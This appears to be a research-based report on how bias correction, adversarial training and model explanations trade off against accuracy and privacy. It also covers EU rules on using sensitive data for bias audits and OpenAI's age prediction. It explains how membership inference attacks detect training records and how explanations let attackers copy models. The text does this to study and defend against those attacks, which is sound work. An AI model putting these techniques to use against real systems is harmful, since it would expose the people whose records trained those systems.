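*ABCFair* (2024) reports the same reversal without simulated errors, on a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off when researchers scored them on those labels, but accuracy rose with fairness on the unbiased labels. The correction methods that did best in the usual comparison, on biased labels, did worse on the unbiased ones, so a developer who relied on it might choose the wrong method.

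*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proved that whenever a fair model falls short of the best accuracy on the given data, there is some ideal population for which the same model is both fair and as accurate as possible. The theorem does not show that this ideal population resembles the real one. To conclude that a measured loss in accuracy is not real, a developer would need evidence of how the labels are wrong, such as an independent recheck of a sample of cases.

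The kind of bias also affects which correction works. Wick and colleagues found that reweighting handled biased labels well but overcorrected when the training data was an unrepresentative sample. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined their work and concluded the opposite, that reweighting corrects a biased sample but not biased labels. If the second finding is right, reweighting may be the wrong correction for projects like Amsterdam's, which used it on partly subjective labels.

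### Equally accurate models

A developer whose model is below the Pareto frontier can make it fairer without losing accuracy. Sharma and colleagues found signs that many models are below it. They estimated the frontier for three datasets, and most of the existing fairness methods they tested fell short of it. Many of these methods also did not reach the best possible accuracy when there was no fairness requirement, perhaps because of overfitting. For the Adult dataset, the estimated frontier is approximate because it relies on probabilities from another trained model.

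Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, explain why a developer often has a choice of equally accurate models. Two models may each be right about 900 of 1,000 applicants but wrong about different people. Such models can result from different input features, different training examples or just different random starting values. Models must agree more as they approach the best possible accuracy, but in practice most are far enough from it to differ. More complex models may differ more, because small changes in training affect them more.

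*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) tested whether retraining alone can produce a fairer model. On many of its datasets, the gap between groups' selection rates varied much more across the retrained models than accuracy did. The paper also offers a rule for ending the search when the expected improvement from further retraining is too small. Its models were small and may not be typical of those that companies build.

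Retraining does not always produce a fair enough model. In their first test on the Kansas data, Rodolfa and colleagues found significant disparities in every uncorrected model, so even the fairest would have left a substantial gap. Separate thresholds solved the problem there, but they may be unlawful in some settings. Black and colleagues wrote in 2022 that US law barred lenders from using race or sex in credit decisions but still let them choose among models that ignored both.

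The same law put pressure on lenders to look for such models, because a lender whose model disadvantaged a protected group could be liable if another method would have met its business needs equally well with less disparity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes similar rules for employment and housing, under which the claimant can point to a less discriminatory alternative. Black, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should bear more of this burden. Under their proposal, a company defending a model with discriminatory effects would have to show that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model.

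Individual decisions are also harder to justify when many models are equally accurate. If a lender uses one model to refuse an applicant, and an equally accurate model would have led to approval, the lender cannot defend the refusal on accuracy alone. It needs another reason for its choice of model, and reducing disparity could be one.

### Where a real cost remains

Some accuracy losses remain even when the labels are correct and the model is well trained. Dutta, Wei and their co-authors attribute many of these losses to features that describe one group less well than another, which makes that group's true cases harder to tell from the rest.

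Suppose scores on an employer's test follow a bell curve, and half of each group is qualified. Qualified people score three standard deviations higher on average than unqualified people in group A, but only two higher in group B. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, the employer wrongly rejects 6.7% of qualified people in group A and 15.9% in group B.

Lowering group B's cut-off until the test rejects 6.7% of its qualified people, the same share as in group A, would raise group B's false positive rate from 15.9% to 30.9% and its overall error rate from 15.9% to 18.8%. Raising group A's cut-off until the test rejects 15.9% of its qualified people would increase error less, taking group A's overall rate from 6.7% to 9.1%, but it would close the gap by rejecting more qualified people in group A without helping anyone in group B. A test that worked as well for group B as for group A would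 close the gap and cut group B's error rate to 6.7%.

Dutta and colleagues worked out when collecting more features has this effect. If better information is unavailable, correcting bias does reduce accuracy. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, notes that if nobody can improve accuracy for the worst-off group, error rates can be equal only if accuracy falls for the others.

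Equal selection rates also do harm when groups have different needs. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) considers a policy of screening people for diabetes if their estimated risk is above 1.5%. The policy would screen about 85% of people overall, but the share would differ between ethnic groups. A health service could equalise the rates by screening the 85% of each group with the highest risk. If 95% of one group were above the threshold, 10% of that group would miss screening they needed. If only 70% of another group were above it, 15% of that group would have tests they did not need. Both groups would be worse off, unless the risk estimates were biased.

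## Fixes that make training data easier to detect

Correcting bias can reduce privacy as well as accuracy. A model trained to be more accurate on a small group may memorise that group's records, and an attacker may then be able to tell whose records were in the training data. Adversarial training can have the same effect, because it also makes a model fit its training examples more closely. Explaining a model's decisions can also help an attacker identify training records, because the explanations reveal more about how the model works.

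### How attackers detect training records

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker already has the record and learns only that the developer used it, but sometimes that is enough to do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was used reveals that they have the disease. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that being in the training data for a model that predicts reoffending reveals a criminal past.

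The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which training lowers on the training examples. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, the usual loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability) is 0.01. If it gives 60%, the loss is 0.51. An attacker might guess that every record with a loss below 0.1 was in the training data.

Researchers often report an attack's accuracy on an equal mix of training records and other records, where guessing scores 50%. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) showed why this average misleads. An attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses about everyone else has an accuracy of 50.05%, the same as a practically useless attack that is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. On a model that classified small photographs, the loss attack was 60% accurate overall. But it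 was right only 48% of the time about the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be training records. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many training records an attack detects at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

An attack with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the records it flags if few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose an attack detects 2% of training records and wrongly flags 0.1% of other records. If half of the candidates were in the training data, about 5% of the flagged records are false positives. That share rises to 31% if 10% of the candidates were in the data, and to 83% if 1% were.

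Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, retested LiRA, the strongest standard attack. LiRA trains many similar models, some with the record being tested and some without, and checks which group the real model's output more closely resembles. Ordinary measures against overfitting weakened the attack considerably. Starting from a model already trained on other data weakened it further and made the model more accurate. The records that LiRA singled out at very low false positive rates varied a lot from one training run to the next.

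Training data is easier to detect when the dataset is small. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks based on a fine-tuned model's scores became less effective as the training data grew. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that models trained on small hospital cohorts often memorise heavily. By contrast, a test in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) found no statistically significant sign that a large model of health records revealed whether a record was in its training data. But a few people can be exposed even when the average risk is low. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) reports that even models that do not overfit can leak a small subset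 of their training data. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) cites an audit by Knolle and colleagues, which found that the risk from medical imaging models was concentrated in a minority of patients and was higher for models with more capacity.

### When bias correction increases the risk

Chang and Shokri trained models with and without a constraint that equalised false positive and false negative rates between groups. They divided people into four subgroups by protected attribute and true outcome, and gave the attacker a separate loss threshold for each. The table shows results for the subgroup that the unconstrained model served worst, in synthetic data and in records of US law students divided by race.

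| Data | Model | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Unconstrained | 47.8% | 41.6% | 60.7% |
| Synthetic | Constrained | 81.2% | 53.8% | 68.3% |
| Law School | Unconstrained | 43.4% | 10.8% | 71.1% |
| Law School | Constrained | 54.3% | 11.8% | 81.8% |

The synthetic subgroup had only about 25 records in each training set. The constraint raised accuracy by 33 points on those records but by only 12 on new ones, so much of the improvement was memorisation. On the Law School data, almost all of the improvement was memorisation, and the subgroup became much easier to detect while gaining only one point of accuracy on new records.

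Chang and Shokri call these subgroups "unprivileged", but they were not always social minorities. The Law School subgroup consisted of members of the majority racial group (84% of the data) who had the unfavourable outcome. They were hard to predict because that outcome was rare.

A model can memorise its training data only if it is complex enough. When Chang and Shokri limited decision trees on the Law School data to a depth of 5, the fairness constraint raised attack accuracy only from 56.1% to 58.3%, compared with a rise from 87.4% to 95.5% at a depth of 15. Correcting the finished model's predictions instead of constraining its training lowered attack accuracy on the synthetic subgroup from 64% to 55%. However, this equalised error rates mainly by cutting accuracy for a better-off subgroup from about 85% to 48%, which is close to levelling down.

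The training method may explain part of the increase. It combines several models into one, and on the COMPAS records the combined model fitted the training data better overall than the unconstrained model (79% accuracy against 72%). Across the tests on real data, attack accuracy rose for 18 of the 20 subgroups, not only those the constraint was supposed to help.

### A wider test of five corrections

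*Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) concluded from Chang and Shokri's results that, in general, group fairness reduces individual privacy. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues found no such rule. They tested five corrections on decision trees, random forests (which average the predictions of many trees) and neural networks. They used ten versions of six real datasets plus a synthetic one, ran three kinds of attack and measured the risk for each subgroup.

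| Correction | What it changes | Effect on membership risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The influence of training examples | Small reductions for decision trees and neural networks |
| Synthetic data | The balance of outcomes in the training data | Reductions on some datasets, but higher risk for some subgroups with neural networks |
| Disparate impact remover | Features linked to the protected attribute | Sometimes up, sometimes down |
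| Exponentiated gradient | The training procedure, through a fairness constraint | Largest reductions for random forests, poor results for the other two |
| Calibrated equalised odds | The finished model's predictions | Attacks did little better than guessing |

The last correction protected privacy but reduced accuracy unpredictably. On the synthetic data, it cut a decision tree's accuracy from 88% to 5% for one subgroup and from 34% to 5% for another. The other four corrections changed overall accuracy by only one to three points, but they shifted accuracy for single subgroups by up to 33 points.

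Smaller subgroups were usually easier to detect, whatever the correction. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which one record's effect on the model's output for that record is proportional to 1/n, where n is the size of its group. Removing one record from a group of 1,000 removes 0.1% of the model's data on that group, while removing one from a group of 20 removes 5%.

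They then added differential privacy, using DP-SGD for the neural networks and a private version of the random forest. In most tests this brought attack accuracy within two points of guessing for every subgroup, but the models lost much more accuracy on some subgroups than on others. Suleymanov and colleagues describe the worst-affected subgroups as having near-random accuracy, although their tables show some below 5%. Since everyone in a subgroup has the same true outcome, accuracy that low means the model almost always predicted the other outcome.

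On bank marketing data, for example, a private random forest lost 55 and 43 points of accuracy on the two subgroups with the favourable outcome, leaving accuracy below 5% for both. It gained 14 and 3 points on the two subgroups with the unfavourable outcome, which is far more common. The losses therefore depended more on outcome than on age, the protected attribute. Here too, fairness measures often improved as the model became less useful.

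Combining the two fixes could reduce accuracy further. On the COMPAS records divided by race, one subgroup lost 30 points of accuracy with differential privacy alone and 54 points with the exponentiated gradient correction as well. Another COMPAS subgroup lost up to 49 points even under looser privacy, at an ε of 3 or 5, and attackers could still detect its members better than by guessing in nine of ten tests. Differential privacy did not cause every failure. On the Law School data, neural networks were right about fewer than 5% of people with the unfavourable outcome even without it.

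### Why the results differ

The studies are compatible if the risk depends on how a correction makes groups more equal. The risk rises when the model is complex enough to memorise and the worse-off subgroup is small or hard to predict, because the model can then satisfy the constraint on the training data without learning much about new people. Suleymanov and colleagues' results for exponentiated gradient, the constraint method that Chang and Shokri also used, fit this pattern. The method did poorly on single decision trees, the models on which Chang and Shokri had found higher risks in real data. A developer can check for this problem by testing whether a correction improves each subgroup's accuracy much more on training records than on new ones.

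A correction can make training data harder to detect when it makes a model less confident about most of its training records. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to recognise smiles in photographs, with 90% of the training images from one sex. Correcting the resulting bias raised the networks' accuracy on a balanced test set from 87.6% to 90.5% and lowered the accuracy of a standard attack for detecting training data from 59.8% to 53.2%.

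The protection disappeared when the attacker could compare the original model's scores with the corrected model's. Attack accuracy then rose to 60.6%, slightly above its level before the correction. The comparison helped much more when attackers tried to infer a person's sex, which they got right 56.5% of the time with the original model's scores, 47.5% with the corrected model's and 75.2% with both. An attacker could get both sets of scores by recording a commercial model's answers before and after the company fixed it. Any update gives attackers two models to compare, so this danger may not be specific to bias correction. Companies can reduce it by publishing decisions without confidence scores, but doctors and lenders often need the scores.

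Whether a correction appears safe also depends on the attack used to test it. Suleymanov and colleagues included LiRA but mainly reported average attack accuracy, which can miss a few highly exposed people. *Exposing Hidden Vulnerabilities* (Purkait, Brighton and Keuleers, 2025) found that, at very low false positive rates, common attacks underestimated leaks under three bias corrections, especially for sensitive subgroups. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem when comparing risk across handwritten digits. In two average-based tests, DP-SGD appeared to slightly widen the gap between the most and least exposed digits. In a test with a separate threshold for each record, the gap in ordinary training was larger, at 4.9 points, and DP-SGD narrowed it to 3.5. *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) showed that fairness can prevent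 unequal exposure only against limited kinds of attacker.

### Adversarial training

A change to an image that a person would hardly notice can make a model misclassify it. Adversarial training defends against this by training the model on the most damaging small changes. It looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ r of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct answer, d a change no larger than r, and L the loss. For each example, the program first searches for the change that raises the loss most, usually by taking several small steps in the direction that increases it. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered example. The search makes training take several times more computation.

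Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Accuracy rose from 3.5% to 45.8% on altered images but fell from 95.2% to 87.3% on ordinary ones.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that such a loss can be unavoidable. They imagined data in which one strong feature matches the correct answer 95% of the time and many weak features are each only slightly related to it. A model that averages the weak features can be almost perfectly accurate. But an attacker who shifts each of them a little can reverse their relationship to the answer, so a robust model has to rely on the strong feature and accept 95% accuracy. If a model is wrong about a share e of ordinary inputs, then

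accuracy on altered inputs ≤ e × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19e

A model with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs can therefore be right about at most 19% of altered ones.

Real photographs may not resemble this example. *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that images of different classes in standard datasets are further apart than the usual attacks can move them. A model could therefore, in principle, be both accurate and robust on those datasets, though nobody had found a way to train one. Larger models and more training data have since reduced the accuracy lost in making a model robust. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached about 94% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 74% on altered ones. Both figures are higher than in the 2018 result, although the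 best ordinary models exceed 99% on unaltered images.

The average also hides differences between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied an adversarially trained model that correctly classified 93% of ordinary car images and 67% of altered ones, but only 65% and 17% of cat images. The dataset had equal numbers of car and cat images, and ordinary training produced a smaller disparity. Some classes are harder to separate from similar ones, and requiring a safety margin around every training image makes the model misclassify more images from those classes.

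The same margin makes training data easier to detect, because keeping the loss low in a whole region around each training example gives that example more influence on the model. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that correctly classified about 96% of altered training images but about 47% of altered new ones. Membership inference was about 75% accurate on this model, compared with 57% on an ordinary one. Across their tests, defences increased the attacker's advantage over guessing by up to 4.5 times. This is further evidence against Sanderson and colleagues' view that privacy and robustness support each other.

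Those measurements are averages from older attacks, and Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers need to revisit such results with stronger attacks. Some of the leak may also be avoidable. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that models eventually perform worse on new altered images when adversarial training runs long, and that stopping early largely prevents this. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) found that reducing overfitting weakens membership inference on ordinary models, so early stopping might also reduce the leak from adversarial training. It would not necessarily remove the leak, because the training objective itself gives each example extra influence.

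### Explanations

A feature-based explanation lists how much each input contributed to a decision. For a refused loan, it might show that debt counted heavily and income slightly. Many methods calculate these figures from the gradient, which here measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. Training tends to make a model confident about its training records, so small changes to them hardly affect the output and the figures vary little. The figures vary more for an unfamiliar record near the decision boundary.

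Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) showed in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* that attackers can use this difference to infer whether a record was in the training data. Gradient-based explanations leaked a significant amount about individual training records. In a first version from 2019, an attacker who saw only feature-based explanations did about as well as one who used the best existing attacks on the model's predictions. Explanations therefore create a risk even if a company hides its model's confidence scores.

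Example-based explanations are more dangerous because they justify a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most. A bank that used them would show applicants other customers' files. The 2019 version reported that attackers could use these explanations to reconstruct significant parts of the training set, and that minorities and unusual cases were more exposed. A record that resembles few others is likely to be among the most influential for any similar query.

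Explanations can also help someone copy a model. Suppose a credit score is a weighted sum of 100 features. Each score gives an attacker one equation, so finding all the weights takes 100 well-chosen queries, but a single gradient-based explanation lists every weight. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for simple two-layer neural networks, where the number of explanations an attacker needs does not depend on the number of input features.

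Counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if you earned £2,000 more", reveal where a model's decision changes. In *Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used them to build accurate copies of models with few queries. The developer can lose business to a copy. An attacker can also use the copy, instead of sending suspicious queries to the original, to look for inputs that the original would misclassify.

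Adding noise to explanations protects the training data but makes the explanations less faithful to the model. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2022) presents a method that saves privacy budget by reusing earlier explanations, but stronger privacy still lowered the quality of the explanations.

The noise distorts explanations most for unusual people, because few others resemble them. Suppose a bank explains a decision by averaging how much each feature mattered for n similar customers, with each customer's figure between 0 and 1. One customer can shift the average by at most about 1/n, so the standard noise has a scale of 1/(n × ε). Suppose also that ε is 1 for each feature and the true averages are 0.15 for debt and 0.10 for income. With 1,000 similar customers, the noise would almost never change which feature ranked first. With 20, it would reverse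 the ranking about 28% of the time, and the applicant might work on the wrong problem.

If the developer trained the model with differential privacy, explanations calculated only from the model need no extra noise, because the model's privacy guarantee covers them too. These explanations are faithful to the model, but differential privacy usually makes the model less accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover example-based explanations, because they use the training records themselves.

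## Protections that need more personal data

Bias correction and adversarial training can expose people whose records a developer already holds. Other protections require an organisation to collect personal data it would not otherwise need. An employer needs some information about ethnicity to compare a hiring model's errors across ethnic groups, and a chatbot company needs some evidence of age to treat children differently from adults.

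### Why leaving out ethnicity does not remove bias

Deleting ethnicity from the data seems to help privacy, but it often fails to prevent bias because other features carry much of the same information.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B applied to a bank for loans. The groups were equally likely to repay, but staff approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The bank now trains a model to imitate the staff's decisions. Before training, the bank deletes the column that records each applicant's group but keeps the district where the applicant lives.

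| District | Group A | Group B | Approved by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 200 | 480 + 80 = 560 (56%) |
| South | 200 | 800 | 120 + 320 = 440 (44%) |

If the model always predicts the likelier decision, it approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south. It therefore approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap three times the staff's, although its data didn't include anyone's group. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) notes that researchers have repeatedly found this kind of bias in models whose data left out the sensitive attribute. Amsterdam's welfare model also showed it, although the city had removed nationality and postcodes.

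The bank could also delete the district, but this may make the model worse at judging credit risk. A postcode can reflect job security as well as race, as Binns and Gallo pointed out in a 2019 blog post for the UK's data protection regulator.

The problem will not show up in the bank's overall figures either. If a model wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 reliable applicants, it may be refusing 10% of each group, or 5% of the 800 in group A and 30% of the 200 in group B. The bank needs a record of each person's group to tell these cases apart. Binns and Gallo describe a second conflict between privacy and fairness, which arises when a model performs badly on a minority because it was trained on few examples. The remedy may be to collect more data about the people for whom the model already performs worst.

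### What European law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used for identification, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* points out that the list omits sex, age and marital status, which the UK's Equality Act covers. An employer can therefore check a hiring model for bias against women under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but needs an exception to check it for bias against an ethnic minority.

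Explicit consent is one exception, though people who agree to state their ethnicity may differ from those who refuse. Another covers substantial public interest but needs a basis in EU or national law. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) found no EU-level exemption for detecting bias, even though indirect discrimination is hard to detect without sensitive data.

Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created such an exemption. *It's complicated* (2025) cites it as an example of the Act giving developers rights as well as burdens. The exemption applied only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and only to their providers, the organisations that develop them.

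The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that exemption with a broader one, Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Organisations that merely use a high-risk system, and those that develop or use other AI systems and models, may now also process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if the suspected bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The lawmakers give the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. They did not require these organisations to look for bias.

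Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
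- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The final law requires both old and new users to show that the processing is strictly necessary.

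*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024), written about the original article, describes two recruitment scenarios. A company that meets all the conditions can probably use applicants' ethnic origin to correct a bias, but it breaks both the AI Act and the GDPR if it then uses the same data for any other purpose.

The duty to delete personal data protects people against later misuse, but it makes it harder to notice when bias returns. The bias in Amsterdam's model reversed when the city tried the model on new applicants. An organisation that had deleted its ethnicity data after the first correction would have to ask people for it again before it could detect such a reversal.

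### Auditing without holding the attribute

An auditor can guess people's ethnicity from their names or addresses instead of asking. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of the people in group A who should not be flagged and 30% of those in group B, and the auditor guesses correctly for 80% of each group. If each group has 1,000 such people, the auditor labels 800 people from group A and 200 from group B as A. The model has wrongly flagged 80 + 60 = 140 of them, or 14%. The same calculation gives 26% for those labelled B, so the audit finds a gap of 12 percentage points when the true gap is 20.

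The measurement is less accurate for small minorities. With 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, 180 of the 260 people labelled B belong to group A, and the measured gap is less than 6 points.

Guessing people's groups can also exaggerate a gap. In the bank example, an auditor who guessed each applicant's group from their district would label everyone in the north A and everyone in the south B. Because the model approves everyone in the north and no one in the south, the auditor would report a gap of 100 percentage points instead of 60. The error arises because the guesses and the model both rely on the district.

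If the errors are random, an auditor who knows the error rate can correct for them. For example, if the groups are the same size and 80% of the guesses are right, dividing the measured gap by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 gives the true gap of 20 points. But measuring the accuracy of the guesses requires a sample of people who have stated their ethnicity. The GDPR also applies to guessed ethnicity, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals sensitive details gets the same protection as the details themselves.

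A second approach is for a trusted third party to hold the sensitive attribute. Applicants tell an independent body their ethnicity, the company sends that body its decisions under coded names, and the body returns only the error rates for each group. These figures are as accurate as people's answers. The company is never told anyone's ethnicity, but the independent body becomes a target for thieves, and its reports can still reveal an applicant's ethnicity. If it counts 20 members of a minority one day and 21 the next, after a single new application, the company can tell which group the new applicant belongs to. Adding noise to the counts would hide this but make the figures for small groups less reliable.

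The law complicates this arrangement because a company that holds ethnicity data under Article 4a may not pass them to another party. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the rule into practical checks, such as whether the company has disabled exports and whether outsiders can access its cloud storage. An independent body that collects the data itself avoids the transfer but needs its own legal basis, because Article 4a names only providers and deployers. Alternatively, outsiders can design tests for the data holder to run, as journalists did with the city of Amsterdam, but they then have to trust the holder's results.

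Encrypted computation reduces the need for trust. In secret sharing, one version of it, each applicant's phone splits their answer about minority membership into two numbers, one for the company and one for an auditor. The phone picks the first at random between 0 and 99, then chooses the second so that the last two digits of their sum are 01 for a member of the minority and 00 for anyone else. Neither number reveals anything by itself. To count the minority members among three wrongly flagged applicants, the company and the auditor each add up their own three numbers and publish only the last two digits of the total.

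| Applicant | Minority member? | Company's number | Auditor's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 37 | 64 |
| Second | No | 82 | 18 |
| Third | Yes | 5 | 96 |
| Last two digits of total | | 24 | 78 |

The two totals add up to 102, whose last two digits are 02, so the model wrongly flagged two members of the minority. Real systems use much larger numbers. The method fails if the company and the auditor secretly combine their numbers. Counting this way takes little computation or communication, but training a fairer model on split data takes far more of both, and nobody can check the split records for mistakes. Article 4a also does not specify whether giving an auditor half of a split answer counts as giving another party access.

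Guessing is the only one of these methods that works when people decline to answer, and it has the largest errors.

### Age prediction at OpenAI

Age checks pose a similar problem on a larger scale, because a service that uses them to protect children has to check adults too. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, 2025). The following month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that the three principles in its title conflict.

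Altman put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. An adult could get help with a story that depicts a suicide, for example, but a teenager could not. If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would try to contact the authorities. OpenAI would predict users' ages from how they used ChatGPT and treat doubtful cases as under 18. In some cases or countries, it might also ask for an identity document, which Altman called a worthwhile privacy compromise for adults.

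OpenAI began using age prediction on its consumer plans in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the account's age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of people's conversations. Altman had written that such conversations might be among the most sensitive records people ever create, so the system that protects teenagers uses the data he most wanted to keep private.

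If the predictor flags an account, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Adults can keep using ChatGPT with the restrictions or lift them through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once it is verified, so where verification is available, users can replace continuous profiling with a single disclosure.

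### How many adults have to prove their age

Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 users are minors. An age predictor catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 adults. Of the 185 people flagged, 90 are adults, so the false discovery rate is about 49%, even though the predictor is right about at least 90% of each group. As with attacks that detect training records, the share of wrong flags would be higher if fewer users were minors.

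Treating doubtful cases as minors flags more adults. If a more cautious setting caught 99 of the 100 minors but flagged 25% of adults, it would protect four more minors, and 135 more adults would have to prove their age, or about 34 for each extra minor.

OpenAI's age predictor at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report in March 2026. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million people. The report doesn't include the rate at which adults were mistaken for minors, which is needed to judge the predictor because a company can always miss fewer minors by flagging more adults. The harm from missing a minor also depends on what adults are allowed to do. OpenAI had planned to allow them erotic conversations but postponed the launch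 indefinitely in early March, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems.

Some errors come from the signals an age predictor uses. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* points out that a child who uses a parent's computer may be assigned the parent's profile, and the predictor can then make a wrong estimate with high confidence. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were mistaken for minors and resented having to hand over more personal details to correct the company's mistake.

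### Errors in estimating age from a face

A selfie check may make further mistakes, which affect some people more than others. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested age-estimation software for the US standards agency NIST on millions of photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. In their August 2025 update, the average error for people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration-office photos ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years, depending on the algorithm.

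Because of such errors, a shop or website with an age limit of 18 may accept only people who look at least 25 and ask everyone else for other proof of age. The table shows the percentage of 17-year-olds whom four algorithms wrongly accepted under this rule, by sex and region of birth.

| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
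|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 001 | 4 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Innovatrics 001 | 17 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Dermalog 002 | 11 | 29 | 31 | 7 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Neurotechnology 000 | 39 | 24 | 12 | 76 | 36 | 6 |

Most algorithms wrongly accepted girls more often than boys, but the pattern varied between algorithms. Neurotechnology's algorithm accepted three-quarters of the East African boys, while Dermalog's did worst on girls from East Asia and Eastern Europe. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, as the margin of error for Innovatrics on East African girls was 4 percentage points. Changing the algorithm would often do more than adjusting the age threshold.

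A safety margin burdens young adults. With the threshold set at 25, Idemia's second algorithm wrongly accepted 1.9% of 17-year-olds, the lowest share of any algorithm in the update. But it also accepted only 3% of 18-year-olds and 10% of 20-year-olds, so nearly all adults of those ages would have to provide other proof of age. Raising the threshold to 28 cut the share accepted to 0.7% of 17-year-olds and 3.3% of 20-year-olds.

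A May 2026 NIST update found smaller average errors and demographic differences among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. However, NIST's results do not measure OpenAI's error rate. The August 2025 update lists no algorithm from Persona, and the tests do not cover disguises, cosmetics or repeat attempts in front of a camera.

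Hanaoka and colleagues could measure these differences only because government files recorded people's ages and sometimes their sex and country of birth. The files did not record ethnicity, so the researchers used region of birth as a stand-in. An age-check company that stores nothing about its users protects their privacy but cannot run the same test on them.

### Proving age without revealing identity

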